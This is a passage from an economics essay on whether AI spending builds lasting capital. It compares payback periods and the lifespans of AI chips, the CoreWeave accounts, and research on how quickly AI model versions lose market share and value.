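Without a power limit, the owner could add new chips elsewhere and keep the old one running as long as it earned more than 30 cents an hour. With the limit, keeping the old chip is better than replacing it only if it earns less than 80 cents. Brightman is therefore right that scarce power can push working chips into retirement. But if the new chip will have only three good years, its full cost rises to about $1.90 an hour, and replacement pays only when the old chip earns more than $1.60. Short chip lives thus discourage the rapid replacement he describes.

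So far, companies have not rushed to replace old chips. Nvidia said in late 2025 that six-year-old A100s were fully in use, at a time when Microsoft was short of space and power. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending guidance by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity.

### Bananas and railways

Paul Kedrosky, an investor at SK Ventures and a fellow at MIT, also sees AI hardware as perishable. "These are not railroads—we aren’t building century-long infrastructure," he wrote in July 2025, as quoted by Willison (2025). He told Krugman in December that a data centre full of AI chips is like a warehouse full of bananas. Krugman compared it to shale wells, an analogy he thought he had first heard from the investor Jim Chanos. A shale well's output falls quickly, so a company has to keep drilling to hold production steady.

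Technology companies often reply that they are building a "powered shell", a building with electricity and cooling that can take new chips later. Kedrosky answers that chips make up 60 to 70% of the cost, so someone who got the shell for free would still face most of the bill. The Bank of Italy economists' rack estimate supports him on the cost. He also worries that local officials are giving data centres large tax breaks because they think they are getting long-lived factories.

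Duffy (2025), in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, reports Kedrosky's view that data centres, unlike idle fibre-optic cable, won't stay as useful without continued spending on new chips. An unused chip becomes obsolete as fast as a busy one, so its owner can't wait for demand to catch up.

Railway track was a less durable investment than it first appears. Kedrosky himself says in Thompson (2026), *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, that companies eventually abandoned about half of the track they had built at the peak of the 19th-century boom. Track can last for generations, but only if someone wants to run trains on it. A fair comparison would count only the track and chips that stay in use, and the track would still last much longer.

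Kedrosky and Brightman disagree about why chips lose value. Brightman blames obsolescence, while Kedrosky told Krugman that the main cause is heat from training models around the clock, which makes chips fail after about two and a half years on average. If so, replacement would be needed to maintain output, because broken chips do no work. But Kedrosky also said that a data centre with 10,000 to 20,000 chips should expect a failure every three or four hours, which implies an average life of about three and a half to nine years. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Duffy that about 9% of AI chips fail each year. At that rate, three quarters would still work after three years and more than half after six. Wear adds to the replacement bill, but at Bader's rate it would not be the main reason to expect chips to last only three years.

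### An arms race

Brightman doesn't think the companies are being foolish. Each has a very profitable business to protect: Amazon its cloud services, Microsoft its office software, Alphabet its search advertising and Meta its social networks. A company that falls behind in AI could lose customers to the other three, and that might cost more than buying too many chips.

An invented example shows how sensible decisions can leave everyone worse off. Two rivals each earn $100 billion a year. Either can spend $30 billion on AI, and if only one does, it takes $40 billion of profit from the other. The table shows what one company earns in each case.

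| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| Company spends | $110 billion | $70 billion |

The company earns $10 billion more by spending, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both spend and each ends up with $70 billion instead of $100 billion. Brightman cites the fibre boom of the late 1990s as a real example. Each operator expanded to avoid falling behind, prices collapsed and investors took the losses.

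Investors may not be able to stop such a race. Kedrosky told Thompson that investors had rewarded announcements of AI spending two years earlier but had begun to punish them by late 2025. He expects companies to keep spending anyway, because investors would assume that the first one to stop had given up its place in the market, and would punish it too. He also thinks companies announce enormous budgets partly to scare off competitors.

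The result changes if AI brings in new business. If both companies spend and each gains $50 billion of new profit, each ends up with $120 billion and the spending pays off. There is some evidence of new demand. Thompson became less sure that AI was a bubble after Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months, and Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028.

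Profits are harder to judge. Brightman told Tully in April that the companies "lose more and more money" as they add computing power. Yet *Moat or Mirage?* (Brightman, 2026), published in July, puts operating margins at Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses at around 30%. Those margins include ordinary cloud services and are calculated using the long accounting lives he disputes, so they don't refute him, but they make it hard to argue that the race has already destroyed the returns. If it destroys them later, the equipment will still have done useful work, and customers will have benefited through lower prices.

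### What would prove Brightman wrong

Brightman names four conditions under which the spending would build lasting capital. Demand for computing must grow faster than hardware becomes obsolete, computing prices must rise to cover full costs, power limits must ease, and competition must weaken. He says that if even one condition fails, a significant share of the spending will be churn.

That is too strict, because some conditions can substitute for others. Scarce power limits the supply of computing, which helps owners charge enough to cover their costs, while plentiful power would let every company expand and could push prices down. Prices also don't have to rise if costs fall far enough. Meta told investors in October that its AI product Muse takes a lot of computing to run, but that it expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Strong competition would also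 do less damage in a fast-growing market.

Demand is the most important condition, and it looked strong in late 2026. Brightman worries that it may not stay strong for long enough. Businesses often need years to reorganise around a new technology, and until they do, they may not gain enough from AI to pay its full cost. Railways could last long enough for towns and farms to grow up along their routes, but a company whose chips earn most of their money in three years may have to buy another set before its customers are ready to pay for the first.

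## The case that payback matters more than lifespan

A company can still do well with chips that earn most of their money in three years, if the chips earn enough. Suppose one machine costs $100, brings in $60 a year after running costs and is worthless after three years. Another also costs $100 but brings in $8 a year after running costs for thirty years. The long-lived machine takes in more money, $240 against $180. But if investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere, the short-lived machine's income is worth $149 on the day of purchase, and the long-lived machine's only $75.

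An investment is worth making when the present value of its expected revenue exceeds its price. The finance professor Patric Hendershott cites Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's 1967 work for this principle. A long life helps only to the extent that the later years bring in revenue, and later revenue is worth less in present value.

CoreWeave, the neocloud, has built its business on this reasoning. It generally orders chips only after a customer has signed a contract to rent them, usually for two to five years at a fixed price, and the customer has to pay whether or not it uses them. If the contract covers the cost of the chips, any rent they earn afterwards is extra. In CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, chief executive Michael Intrator tells shareholders that the founders were risk managers before they built clouds, and that their instinct was to "never outrun our contracts".

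### The user cost of a chip

The amount a chip must earn in a year, after running costs, is its user cost. Imagine an owner who buys a chip for *P*, rents it out for a year and then sells it. The rent and the resale price together must equal the purchase price plus the return *r* that the money could have earned elsewhere:

rent + resale price = *P*(1 + *r*)

The resale price depends on the market for new chips and on the old chip's age. If the price of a new chip of the same power changes by a fraction *p* during the year, and a year-old chip is worth a fraction *d* less than that new one, the owner can sell for *P*(1 + *p*)(1 − *d*). Substituting this into the equation and dropping the product of *p* and *d*, which is usually small, gives the standard formula:

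user cost = *P*(*r* + *d* − *p*)

When prices fall, *p* is negative, so the user cost goes up. Take the $42,000 chip from Nvidia's rack, with a required return of 10% and a loss of 15% from age. If new chips of equal power hold their price, the owner needs $10,500 in the first year. If their price falls by 20%, the owner needs $18,900. Someone who waits a year can buy the same computing power for less and charge less for it, so the earlier buyer has to recover more of the cost before that happens. (The draft by Bontadini and colleagues prints the price term with the opposite sign in its main equation, but a footnote gives the standard form.)

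A company that uses its own chips has a user cost too. The encyclopedia entry *User Cost* describes such a firm as renting its assets to itself at the price other firms would pay. Meta's chips, for example, have to bring in enough extra advertising or other revenue to cover that implicit rent.

This formula makes it easy to count obsolescence twice. In the example with falling prices, the chip loses 32% of its value in a year, from $42,000 to about $28,600, mostly because new computing power gets cheaper. Somebody who takes a *d* of 32% from second-hand prices and also sets *p* at −20% will get a user cost of about $26,000, when the right answer is under $18,000. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statisticians, includes normal obsolescence in its definition of depreciation, so a rate that follows this definition may already contain the effect of better chips. One can either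 put obsolescence in *p* and keep *d* for age alone, or put the whole fall in the chip's value in *d* and set *p* to zero.

### A payback of about a year

Carpinelli and her co-authors at the Bank of Italy make the most favourable estimate of how quickly AI hardware pays for itself. They compare the $4.5 million cost of installing a rack with the rents cloud companies listed in October 2025. A year's rent for a rack was $6.6 million at CoreWeave, $6.7 million at Amazon and $10.1 million at Oracle, against running costs of about $0.2 million. Carpinelli and her colleagues conclude that the investment pays for itself in about a year, and that short payback periods usually offset the chips' short lives.

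On those figures alone, the payback would take five to nine months. The final estimate is about a year, with a wide margin for error, because the figures omit several things. An owner also pays for staff and for the software that manages the rentals. Some chips stand idle or break, and customers with long contracts get discounts. But the owner can also charge extra for storage and networking.

The next table shows how much the result depends on list prices and full use. The half-price discount is an assumption, since cloud companies rarely publish what their large customers pay.

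| Rent per chip | Share of hours rented | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| $16.00 an hour (Oracle's list price) | 100% | 5 months |
| $10.50 an hour (CoreWeave's list price) | 100% | 8 months |
| $10.50 an hour | 70% | 12 months |
| $5.25 an hour | 70% | 25 months |
| $5.25 an hour, after six idle months | 70% | 31 months |

AI systems often sit idle for months after they are bought. CoreWeave pays for its systems on delivery and typically needs three months to install them, and a site waiting for power can take much longer. At the end of March 2026, $9.6 billion of CoreWeave's $40.9 billion of property and equipment was still under construction and earning nothing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, Adding It Up*.

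### What CoreWeave has earned

CoreWeave's accounts are a better test than list prices because 96% of its 2024 revenue came from long-term contracts. In its stock market listing prospectus, CoreWeave (2025) expected an average payback of about two and a half years, measured by adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and employees' share awards. Interest is a large cost to leave out. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) puts it at $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, which was 23% of revenue.

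The payback figure also depends on prepayments. Customers typically paid 15 to 25% of a contract's value in advance, and CoreWeave subtracted that money from its investment when calculating payback. But CoreWeave usually has to earn the prepayment in the last months of the contract, when the customer pays nothing more. For a four-year contract with a 20% prepayment and the 64% profit margin CoreWeave reported for 2024, a payback of two and a half years on CoreWeave's own cash equals about three and three quarter years on the full cost of the equipment.

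More recent accounts look worse. In *CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years*, Cape Fear Advisors calculated that each dollar of equipment in service brought in 26.5 cents of annualized revenue and 12.8 cents of annualized EBITDA in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the equipment would take nearly eight years to pay for itself before interest, while CoreWeave expects its computing equipment to last six. The 27 years in the title includes interest at CoreWeave's average rate of 9.1%, charged on the full price throughout, and assumes that spare cash earns nothing. The figure would be about 14 years if CoreWeave paid off its debt gradually, and about nine on the most generous assumptions.

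A single quarter's results are an imperfect guide to a fast-growing company. The calculation divides revenue earned over three months by the equipment in service on the last day, some of which had only just started to generate revenue. Some overheads also support data centres that have yet to open. Quarterly revenue rose by about 75% over the following six months, to $3.66 billion in the third quarter, although Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes an analyst who still called the company "a structurally challenged business".

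But the gap between list prices and these accounts is too large for timing to explain. CoreWeave's list price implies $1.47 of yearly revenue for each dollar of equipment, more than five times what the company earned. Most of its fleet was contracted at other prices, and some of it was older hardware. The one-year payback is therefore best read as an estimate for a new, busy rack rented at full price, and few racks meet those conditions.

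### How payback and lifespan interact

Payback alone doesn't show whether an investment is good, because a chip that pays for itself in two years and then becomes worthless has earned its owner no profit. The profit is the cash the chip brings in between payback and the end of its economic life. The next table gives the yearly return for different combinations of payback period and economic life, assuming the chip brings in the same amount of cash every year.

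| Payback | 2-year life | 3-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62% | 84% | 98% |
| 2.5 years | Loss | 10% | 33% |
| 4 years | Loss | Loss | 13% |

With a payback of one year, the owner does very well whether chips last three years, as Brightman says, or six, as the companies say. With CoreWeave's payback of two and a half years, a three-year life gives a return close to the company's cost of borrowing, while a six-year life gives an excellent one. With a payback of four years, a three-year life means a loss. Payback therefore matters more than lifespan when it is very fast, but the evidence from CoreWeave suggests that payback is often slow enough for lifespan to decide the result.

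CoreWeave's contracts support the same conclusion. Their average length rose from four years to five during 2025, according to the company. Longer contracts make its income more secure, but a business that recovered its money in a year would need them less.

### The rent a chip must earn

The same costs also show what rent an owner needs for a given lifespan. Divided among 72 chips, the $4.5 million installation costs $62,500 per chip, including a share of the building, power and cooling, and running costs of $200,000 a year come to about $2,800. If a chip lasts *n* years and has no value at the end, the rent that covers its cost and a return of *r* is:

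rent per hour = [*P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) + yearly running costs] ÷ hours rented per year

The first term works like the yearly payment on a loan. At a 10% return, slightly above CoreWeave's borrowing cost, it is about $25,100 a year over a three-year life and $14,350 a year over six. A chip rented out 70% of the time is in use for 6,132 hours a year. The table's last column assumes that the server rack is worthless at the end but that everything around it, a third of the original cost, keeps its full value.

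| Life | 50% use | 70% use | 90% use | 70% use, a third of the cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $8.86 | $6.33 | $4.92 | $4.71 |
| 3 years | $6.37 | $4.55 | $3.54 | $3.53 |
| 4 years | $5.14 | $3.67 | $2.85 | $2.94 |
| 5 years | $4.40 | $3.14 | $2.44 | $2.59 |
| 6 years | $3.91 | $2.79 | $2.17 | $2.35 |

At 70% use, a three-year chip has to earn $4.55 an hour and a six-year chip $2.79. But keeping the chip busy can matter as much as keeping it longer. A three-year chip at 90% use needs a lower rent than a four-year chip at 70%. Residual value also helps short-lived chips most, because the owner gets the money back sooner. Recovering a third of the cost cuts the required hourly rent by $1.02 after three years and by 44 cents after six.

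Delay has the opposite effect. If the equipment sits idle for its first six months while the owner waits for power, and still becomes obsolete on the same date, the required rent rises from $4.55 to about $5.50 for a three-year life, but only from $2.79 to about $3.07 for a six-year life. An owner who relies on a quick payback therefore needs the building to be ready before buying chips.

The table's running costs may be too low. Based on Cape Fear Advisors' figures, CoreWeave spent nearly 14 cents a year on operations for each dollar of equipment in early 2026, while the Bank of Italy estimate comes to about four cents. CoreWeave's costs include sales staff, managers and rent for buildings, though the table already counts buildings in the purchase price. Using CoreWeave's ratio would raise every figure in the 70% columns by as much as 94 cents an hour.

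A constant rent is also optimistic, since newer chips tend to push down the rent on older ones. If rents fall by 20% a year, and chips are used 70% of the time and have no resale value, a three-year chip has to start at $5.52 an hour to pay for itself and a six-year chip at $4.28. By its last year, the six-year chip earns only $1.40 an hour. Falling rents make every chip harder to pay for, but they narrow the difference between short and long lives. The three-year chip needs 63% more per hour than the six-year chip when rents are constant, but only 29% more at the start when they fall. This is the best argument for the payback view, because when rents fall quickly, the later years bring in so little that an owner should worry mostly about the early ones.

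### Scarcity and investors' money

CoreWeave's list price of $10.50 is more than twice the rent required on a three-year chip at 70% use, and nearly four times that required on a six-year chip. Competition should erode these margins. Bontadini and colleagues note that it pushes an asset's rent towards its user cost, because other companies will buy the same equipment and undercut anyone who charges more. A one-year payback is therefore a sign of a shortage of computing power, and it could disappear even if the chips do not change.

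Carpinelli and colleagues accept that scarcity and strong demand support current margins, and that overbuilding could shrink them considerably. They also think demand could keep growing quickly, since AI is improving and many businesses have yet to adopt it fully. Nobody can forecast this with much confidence. An owner who bought chips early in the shortage may already have recovered the cost, but one who orders now will rent them out in a market with far more capacity.

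CoreWeave's fixed-price contracts could keep it earning today's rents during a later glut, but like Microsoft's, they depend on customers' ability to pay. CoreWeave's largest customer provided 45% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and the next largest provided 20%. Oracle has a similar problem on a larger scale. The rating agency S&P estimated in July that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue, and warned that Oracle might have to find new tenants on worse terms if OpenAI could not pay.

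Developers may rent chips with money from investors as well as from customers. A chip can then pay back its owner before the models trained on it have earned enough to cover the rent. The owner has made a good investment, but the developer's investors have covered the shortfall, and they will get their money back only if the models eventually earn it. A quick payback for the owner is therefore weak evidence that the spending as a whole is productive.

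Critics also point out that some of the money circulates among the same companies. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to CoreWeave and is also one of its customers. Fortune (2025) reports Intrator's answer that companies have to work together to relieve a shortage, as a mining executive had told him about metals. That may explain why suppliers and customers make deals, but it doesn't show how much of the demand comes from people who will keep paying for AI once investors stop funding it.

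If a large customer failed, owners could lose rent and resale value at the same time. Fortune reports that critics of CoreWeave warn that lenders could then sell large numbers of used chips and drive down hardware prices. An owner who was counting on resale value to make up for a slow payback would have to sell at those lower prices.

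## The case that compute is used up in making models

A developer that rents ten thousand chips for three months to train a model ends up with trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and whatever its staff learned along the way. On this view, training uses up the chip-hours, so whether the spending builds lasting capital depends on how long the models and the know-how keep their value.

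The chips themselves last longer, since a chip that has finished training one model can start on the next. But part of the chip's value passes into the models it trains. If the owner of a $42,000 chip spreads its cost over six years and uses it only for training, $7,000 a year becomes part of the cost of the models, much as wear on a crane becomes part of the cost of a building. The view covers only the computing used in development, because when a chip answers a customer's question, the developer sells the answer at once and is left with no asset.

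### Training as investment in model capital

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, count training as investment in "model capital", which improves the answers a developer can sell later. National accountants already treat research and development as investment, and the paper extends that treatment to models.

Korinek and McKelvey estimated American spending on AI computing from electricity use. They worked out how many hours each type of chip could run on the power that data centres consumed, and multiplied those hours by the chips' hourly rents. The total for 2025 was $219 billion. Developers publish little about how they divide their computing, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed that half of the total, about $110 billion, went into developing models. The true share may be higher at some companies. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion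 on inference, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Korinek and McKelvey then imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that imports its chips, electricity and labour. Buying a chip adds nothing to the island's GDP, because the chip is an import, but the computing it performs does count. In 2025 the island produces $110 billion of model building and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $23 billion for power and labour leaves about $251 billion. They suggest that statisticians publish such accounts alongside ordinary GDP.

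These figures are gross, so they don't show how much of the $110 billion is still worth anything a year later. But they are partly based on an estimate that suggests how quickly the value falls, which is that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard drops by about two thirds a year. If a model took $100 million of computing to train, a rival could match it a year later with about $33 million, and nobody would then pay much more than that for the original. The actual loss is probably larger, because customers can usually choose a better model by then.

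### How quickly a version loses its customers

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used sales data to measure the loss of value. They tracked each model version separately, where a version is a set of weights released on one date, with abilities that never change afterwards. The data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to nearly every major developer's models and lets buyers switch between them by changing one line of text. They used archived copies of its web pages to reconstruct how many tokens each version processed every week from February 2024 to October 2026. They then multiplied tokens by posted prices to calculate revenue for 358 versions from 41 developers.

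Zhang and colleagues began measuring four weeks after each new version appeared, because customers need a few weeks to adopt it. They looked most closely at 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability at launch. The median frontier version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks, and 96% after a year.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released a newer version, its share had fallen to about a quarter of that level. The share held by OpenAI's GPT-4o fell in steps as rivals released new models, from a peak of 18% to under 1% a year after launch.

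How fast a model loses share depends heavily on what customers use it for. The next table shows how long frontier versions took to lose half their share of tokens in several categories.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |
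| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |

Programmers gain a lot from a slightly better model, while a translation service may have little reason to replace one that works. The 96% figure is therefore mostly about programming.

The result also applies only to buyers who can switch models easily. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to test each new model in their own systems. The data also exclude developers' own consumer apps, where an old model may lose users even faster because the developer usually moves everyone to the new one on release day.

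Developers keep serving old versions long after most customers have left. Zhang and colleagues found a median service life of 16 months across 141 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. By the time a developer announced a retirement date, typically 11 months after release, the version's share had fallen to 2.5% of its peak, and it had already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace. A model's service life is therefore a poor guide to its value, just as the age of a chip that is still running is a poor guide to the chip's value.

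### Why weights that never wear out lose value

A model trained in 2024 gives answers of the same quality today as it did on the day of its release. It has no physical parts to wear out, so it loses value only by becoming obsolete.

Old model versions usually lose their customers without a price cut, whereas old chips usually stay in use at a lower rent. Developers of closed models, whose weights are not public, changed a version's list price in fewer than 5% of months. Yet the price of a given level of ability fell by about 70% a year, because new versions offered more for the money and buyers moved to them.

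Zhang and colleagues built a model of demand in which a version's share depends on its capability and price relative to everything else on sale. They put capability on a common scale, using results from many benchmark tests, and measured it in standard deviations. A version one standard deviation more capable than another would have about 15 times its share if the two were otherwise alike. A version that stands still while its rivals keep up with the frontier then loses share at a yearly rate of

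*θ*(1 − *s*)*g*

Here *θ* is the sensitivity of demand to capability (2.74), *s* is the version's own share (1.6% on average) and *g* is the yearly advance of the frontier (1.03 standard deviations). The result is a loss of 2.78 log points a year. A loss of *x* log points leaves a fraction *e*⁻ˣ of the original, so this is a fall of about 94% a year.

The formula predicted the average rate across the twelve categories almost exactly, but it was less accurate for individual categories. Programming shares fell about 40% faster than predicted, and translation shares did not fall, though the formula predicted a loss of about 3% a week.

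### Who takes the lost share

A developer can delay its own next release but not a rival's, so it matters whose release causes the loss. Zhang and colleagues used the same demand model to split the decline by cause. In that model, a version's share is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on sale, so an unchanged version loses share only when that total grows.

Nobody can observe total appeal directly, so the researchers assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, kept a constant appeal. If the combined share of those versions fell by 5% in a week, total appeal must have grown by about 5%, and the researchers attributed that growth to the products that had gained share.

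For the 28 frontier versions that were still on sale a year after launch, newer versions from rivals accounted for 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer versions for 14%. Price changes accounted for almost none of it. When the authors allowed for customers who prefer to stay with one developer, the rivals' part was 79% and the developer's own part rose to 36%. (These add up to more than 100% because the old version's own appeal then seems to increase.)

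The share of the decline attributed to rivals depends on which versions are assumed to have kept a constant appeal. It stays between 76% and 90% when the minimum age for those versions is set anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% when the minimum is a year. Under another definition of the frontier, it is 68%. Rivals are very probably the main cause of the decline, but the estimate of four fifths is less certain than the speed of the decline.

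Comparing periods with and without a rival's release can't isolate how much rivals reduce a model's share. An existing version lost about 23% of its share in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, and about 21% in four-week periods with no such release nearby. But popular versions faced a comparable release more than once every two weeks, and customers take more than a month to complete half of their move to a new model, so the quiet periods still include departures that earlier releases set off. The quiet periods also mostly involve versions far from the frontier. Attributing the losses to rivals therefore depends on the demand model.

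### Losing share while revenue holds steady

A model version can lose nearly all of its market share and still bring in almost as much money if the market grows fast enough. Suppose a version earns 10% of a $1 million market, or $100,000. A year later, the market has grown to $12 million and the version's share has fallen by 92%, to 0.77%, but its revenue has fallen by only 8%, to about $92,000.

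That is close to what happened on OpenRouter. Paid revenue there grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, but the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned 8% less than at the start. The 8% figure excludes versions that developers had withdrawn, whose revenue fell faster. It also depends on which versions count as frontier. The fall was 39% when the frontier was defined by comparison with other new releases that week.

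OpenRouter grew twelvefold in a year, which is rare for any market and faster than its suppliers grew. OpenAI's total revenue roughly tripled in a year, and Anthropic's grew about four and a half times. If the market had grown at those rates, the median model version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

Investors need the dollar figures to judge whether a version will cover its cost, but statisticians measure depreciation from the share, because they compare an old asset with a new one on the same date and a growing market raises the earnings of both. Using the share, Zhang and colleagues estimate that versions depreciate by 3.2 log points a year, or 96%, within a range of 91 to 97%.

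With depreciation that fast, most new investment in versions replaces old value. If spending grows steadily at a rate *g* and assets depreciate at a rate *δ*, both in log points, net investment is *g* ÷ (*g* + *δ*) of gross investment. Zhang and colleagues assume spending grows by 0.5 to 1.0 log points (65% to 172%) a year, which makes net investment only 14 to 24% of gross. The share was higher for chips with a three-year life, at 33% on Brightman's method with 60% growth. Allowing for the falling price of new capability raises the figure for versions to at most 35 to 41%.

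### Whether a version pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that short-lived models can still be good investments. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," he said, as The Decoder reports. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit-and-loss accounts) quotes an example in which a company spends $100 million on a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it the next year. In that second year it also spends $1 billion on the next model, so it reports an $800 million loss. The following year, it earns $2 billion from that model and spends $10 billion on another. The company's losses keep growing although each model brings in twice what it cost to train.

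The example leaves out the cost of running the model. If computing for customers costs 70% of revenue, the first model's $200 million in revenue leaves $60 million, which doesn't cover the $100 million spent on training. Running the model would have to cost no more than half of its revenue for it to break even.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model for four months in 2025. During those months, OpenAI earned about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on the computing to serve them, leaving $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, so OpenAI had little time to earn the money back. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to rapidly depreciating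 infrastructure.

They admit that research costs can't be cleanly assigned to a single model. Some of the $5 billion went into work that would help later models, while some of the work behind GPT-5 took place before those four months. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem and got a more favourable result by defining cost more narrowly. For ten closed versions, they compared lifetime revenue, at an assumed profit margin of 60%, with the cost of the final training run alone. The median version earned back 2.6 times that cost, but individual results ranged from 0.1 to 28 times, and most of the cost estimates were low-confidence.

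Amodei's claim may well hold for final training runs, but those are a small part of what developers spend. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final runs of the model versions they released that year. A developer that recovers only the cost of its final runs is therefore far from covering its research costs.

Even the cost of a final training run is hard to recover. At realistic market growth, a version's lifetime revenue is worth only about six to eight months of sales at the rate it reaches four weeks after release. At a 60% margin, a version that cost $500 million to train would need to be selling at a rate of $1.3–1.6 billion a year by then to recover that cost. Developers can accept the risk of a loss on a single version if the work also improves their next models.

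### What the developer keeps

Research and training leave a developer with data, methods, software and partly trained models it can reuse. Zhang and colleagues treat this carried-over capability as a second asset and estimate that it depreciates by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or about 39 to 50%, compared with 96% for versions.

This rate comes from 47 occasions when a developer's release moved it well ahead of the average of the five leading developers. The lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. That is a loss of 0.74 log points a year, or 0.47 when only the larger jumps are counted.

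This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on versions. The plausible range around the first estimate runs from 0.17 to 1.42 log points, and the range around the second includes zero. The extra revenue that followed a jump showed no measurable decline within a year, but that estimate was also imprecise. Leads are also an imperfect measure of know-how. Developers take turns releasing models, so a company is usually furthest ahead just after its own release. Its lead would shrink over the following months even if it had lost no know-how and its next model was nearly ready. A rival that hires the company's engineers can also make the company's methods less valuable without closing the gap in released models.

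The amount of lasting capital that development creates depends on how developers divide their spending between model versions and carried-over capability, and none of them discloses the split. Zhang and colleagues worked through several possible splits for OpenAI and Anthropic, which spent $8.3 billion and $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. In the next table, carried-over capability depreciates at 0.65 log points a year, or 48%. The last two columns apply the same rates to $100 spent once.

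| Share of spending that builds versions | Net investment, OpenAI | Net investment, Anthropic | Left of $100 after 1 year | Left after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 24% | $4 | Under $1 |
| 75% | 27% | 33% | $16 | $7 |
| 50% | 36% | 42% | $28 | $14 |
| 10% | 49% | 57% | $47 | $25 |

The bottom row may be closest to the truth, since final training runs took up less than a tenth of research computing. But developers also run many experiments to improve one particular version, and those experiments may lose their value when the version does. It is about as plausible that half of the spending goes into building particular versions as that a tenth does.

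Even in the bottom row, $100 of development loses more than half its value in a year, while $100 of servers with a six-year accounting life still has a book value of $83. If the models are the real asset, AI spending looks less durable than it does when only the chips are counted. The amounts are also rising fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

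The short life of models benefits the owners of chips. A developer that must release a better model every few months has to keep renting computing power to train it. If models held their value for ten years, developers would need far fewer chips for training. The demand that keeps chips valuable therefore comes partly from how quickly models lose value, and it would weaken if developers could no longer afford to keep replacing their models.

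### Private losses and public gains

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers racing to build better models probably invest less than would be best for society as a whole, even though they destroy the value of each other's models.

When a developer improves its model, it takes some customers from rivals. The developer gains profit that its rivals lose, so society gains nothing from the transfer. Economists call this business stealing, and it encourages too much investment. But customers also get a better model, usually without paying the full value of the improvement. The developer ignores the value they don't pay for when it decides how much to spend, which leads to too little investment.

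Zhang and colleagues estimate that business stealing amounts to 74% of the benefit that customers receive without paying for it. By their estimates, a small improvement in capability is worth 17% more to society than to the developer. The arms race described earlier looked wasteful partly because the example included only the two companies' profits. If their customers had gained more than the $60 billion the companies spent between them, society would have gained overall.

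The 74% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang and colleagues assume that each developer sets its prices to maximise profit, given its rivals' prices. Under that assumption, their formula always gives a figure below 100% as long as some customers use products from outside the group of leading developers, such as free or open models. The data determine only how far below 100% it falls. When they dropped the pricing assumption and used several estimates of how strongly customers respond to price, the figure ranged from 15 to 89%. That range supports the same conclusion, but the estimates of customers' response are uncertain, and one of the main ones implies that developers could raise their profits by charging more.

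The calculation also holds rivals' investment fixed. In a simulated race between two developers, competition always produced less frequent releases than would have been best for society, but the simulation had no stable result when a release cost between 1 and 3% of the market's yearly revenue. The analysis includes only profits, customers' benefits and the cost of computing, so any harm from pollution or dangerous uses of AI would weaken the case for more investment.

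Open models could widen the gap between what developers earn and what society gains. Between early 2024 and the spring of 2026, the best open-weight model moved from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations behind the frontier. Zhang and colleagues calculate that another advance of about that size would reduce business stealing from 74% to 51% of customers' unpaid benefit. It would also roughly double the rate at which a developer that stopped improving would lose customers to open models.

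## How fast AI chips lose their earning power

Brightman puts the useful life of an AI chip at about three years, while the companies that own the chips put it at six. The difference matters even to buyers who care only about payback, unless their chips pay for themselves in about a year. Both sides cite breakdowns, retirement dates and rents, but these measure different things: how long a chip works before it fails, how long its owner keeps it in use, and how much it can still earn.

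### How often chips break

Breakdowns bear on a chip's physical life. The most widely quoted figure comes from Meta, which trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood lists what interrupted the work. It stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta had planned 47 of those stops. Of the other 419, faulty chips caused 148 and the chips' memory caused 72, while software bugs, network faults and other problems caused the rest. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports an estimate that turns the 220 chip-related stops into a yearly failure rate:

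220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

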